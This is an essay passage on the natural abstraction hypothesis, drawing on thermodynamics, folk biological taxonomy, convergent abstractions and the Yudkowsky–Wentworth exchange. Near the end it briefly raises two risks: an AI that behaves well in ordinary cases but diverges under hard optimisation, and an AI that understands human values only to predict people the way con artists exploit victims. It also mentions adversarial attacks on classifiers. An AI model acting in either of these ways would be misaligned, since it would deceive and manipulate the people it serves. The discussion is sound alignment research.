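A related objection is that seemingly natural variables partly reflect choices another observer could have made differently. It applies to temperature, the standard example of a natural abstraction. Physicists define the entropy of a gas by counting the molecular arrangements that fit its large-scale description. Because positions and velocities vary continuously, physicists have to divide the possibilities into cells before counting, and in classical physics the laws of motion don't fix the size of the cells. Without grouping arrangements in this way, the entropy of an isolated gas wouldn't increase at all. Temperature also has no single microscopic meaning. In a dilute gas it corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but radiation has a temperature too and contains no molecules.

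Some of these choices don't affect temperature. Halving the size of every cell doubles every count, which adds the same constant to the entropy of every state. Temperature depends on how entropy changes with energy, so adding a constant leaves it the same. A gas and radiation have different ingredients, but no net heat flows between them when their temperatures are equal. Temperature seems a more natural concept because we can use it to make the same prediction across such different materials.

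The choice of which large-scale properties to track matters more. Suppose a partition separates two isotopes of the same gas, at equal temperature and pressure, and someone removes the partition. An observer who can tell the isotopes apart will say that they mix and that entropy rises, while one who can't will say that nothing has changed. Both can be right because they use different variables, which raises again the dispute over how to divide up the world. But they still agree on the temperature, which fits the weak version of the hypothesis.

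### Categories in brains and cultures

The observer's goals may affect concepts at an early stage. Barrett and Miller (2026) argue that the brain categorizes from the first stages of processing. If they are right, the brain never forms a neutral picture of the world to sort by its needs later. That would support the objection, at least against anyone who thinks perception starts with such a picture.

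However, early categories aren't necessarily arbitrary. An animal that quickly sorts what it sees does better if its categories predict what will happen next, and animals with similar needs may end up with similar categories. We can't learn whether different observers will agree from evidence about when a brain categorizes, so we have to compare observers.

The anthropologist Brent Berlin studied how peoples such as the Tzeltal Maya in Mexico name plants and animals. He found that the basic groups people name in very different societies often correspond closely to the species or genera that biologists recognise. He thought this was because the groups stand out to anyone who looks, while other researchers gave more weight to how people use the plants. Usefulness clearly affects the finer divisions, since farmers often name many varieties of a crop they depend on.

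Broad groups match biology less well. An oak is more closely related to a daisy than to a pine, so "tree" doesn't correspond to a single branch of evolution. The concept is still useful because oaks and pines are both tall and woody and give shade. But it depends partly on which similarities matter to the observer, so "tree", the usual example of a natural abstraction, isn't the only sensible way to group plants.

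Berlin's findings are good evidence that cultures can agree on concepts without copying them. They provide little evidence about AI systems, because all of his subjects had human eyes, brains and bodies that need food. They also concern the things people value, not the values themselves.

### Convergent abstractions

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, takes a middle position. It proposes that minds converge on similar concepts when they have similar data and face similar pressures, and that they may diverge when their design or training changes. The post compares this to the evolution of body shape. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies despite very different ancestors, because both had to swim fast through water. But that shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same sea without one, have a very different shape.

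All computation uses resources, so any system benefits from compressing what it knows. The post therefore predicts that aliens would have concepts of arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. Aliens of roughly our size who did similar things would probably also have concepts like "container" and "tool". The post predicts that they would share "money" or "promise" only if they studied us.

The post's main evidence comes from work by Fort and colleagues on image classifiers. An ordinary classifier labels normal photographs as people do, but a barely visible change can make it label an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once, requiring consistent answers. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For example, one attack turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring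 it green and adding spikes. The training data still came from people's photographs, so the human-like concepts depended on both the data and the consistency requirement.

This hypothesis fits the rest of the evidence better than either extreme. AlphaZero had the same rules and goal as human players and learned similar piece values, whereas networks in Ziyin and Chuang's model need not converge if they learn to predict different things. However, the hypothesis explains these results partly because it is so broad. Almost any result will fit it unless someone specifies in advance which pressures matter for which concepts.

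One commenter also doubted that this hypothesis differed from the natural abstraction hypothesis. If minds only have to share the pressures to predict accurately and use resources efficiently, nearly all capable minds do, and the two hypotheses predict much the same thing. Their predictions differ for concepts that need more specific pressures, and "good" may be one of these. Another commenter suggested that human moral instincts evolved because we are social primates who cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. Human cultures might then converge on "good" while intelligent insects with a queen did not. Someone replied that having a moral instinct isn't the same as having a moral concept, since people understand perfect selfishness and perfect altruism without being perfectly selfish or perfectly altruistic.

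The difference would affect how much people should trust AI systems. The post mentions Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model that some people believe learned a fairly general concept of goodness. If that concept is natural, training a capable system on human data might give it a concept close enough to ours to rely on. If systems converge on it only under narrow conditions, a system could agree with us in almost every ordinary case and still diverge when it optimises hard for what it considers good, as the ordinary classifier does with a slightly altered apple. The post leaves open which is true, and ordinary conversations with the model can't settle it because the model would be expected to behave well in them either way.

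### Having a concept and acting on it

A system could understand human values perfectly and use that understanding only to predict us. Con artists do this when they work out what their victims care about. Yudkowsky told Wentworth he doubted that developers could reliably make an AI system pursue *any* goal they chose, even if the system had a suitable concept. He guessed that they disagreed more about this than about whether an AI's concepts would be alien.

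Wentworth replied that they probably didn't disagree, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to reliably point systems at the right concept either. This makes the natural abstraction hypothesis less useful than *Alignment By Default* suggests, since that post relies on training to make the connection. He mentioned "retargeting the search" as an example of what might work instead. This means finding the part of a system that searches for ways to reach a goal and connecting it directly to the right concept.

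Researchers can do something loosely similar with simple concepts. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, replaced "France" with "China" inside a language model. But such swaps often failed, even though the researchers knew which concept they wanted to insert and what the right answers were. Wentworth warned that with human values, researchers don't know what kind of thing they are looking for, so they might not recognise the concept if they found it.
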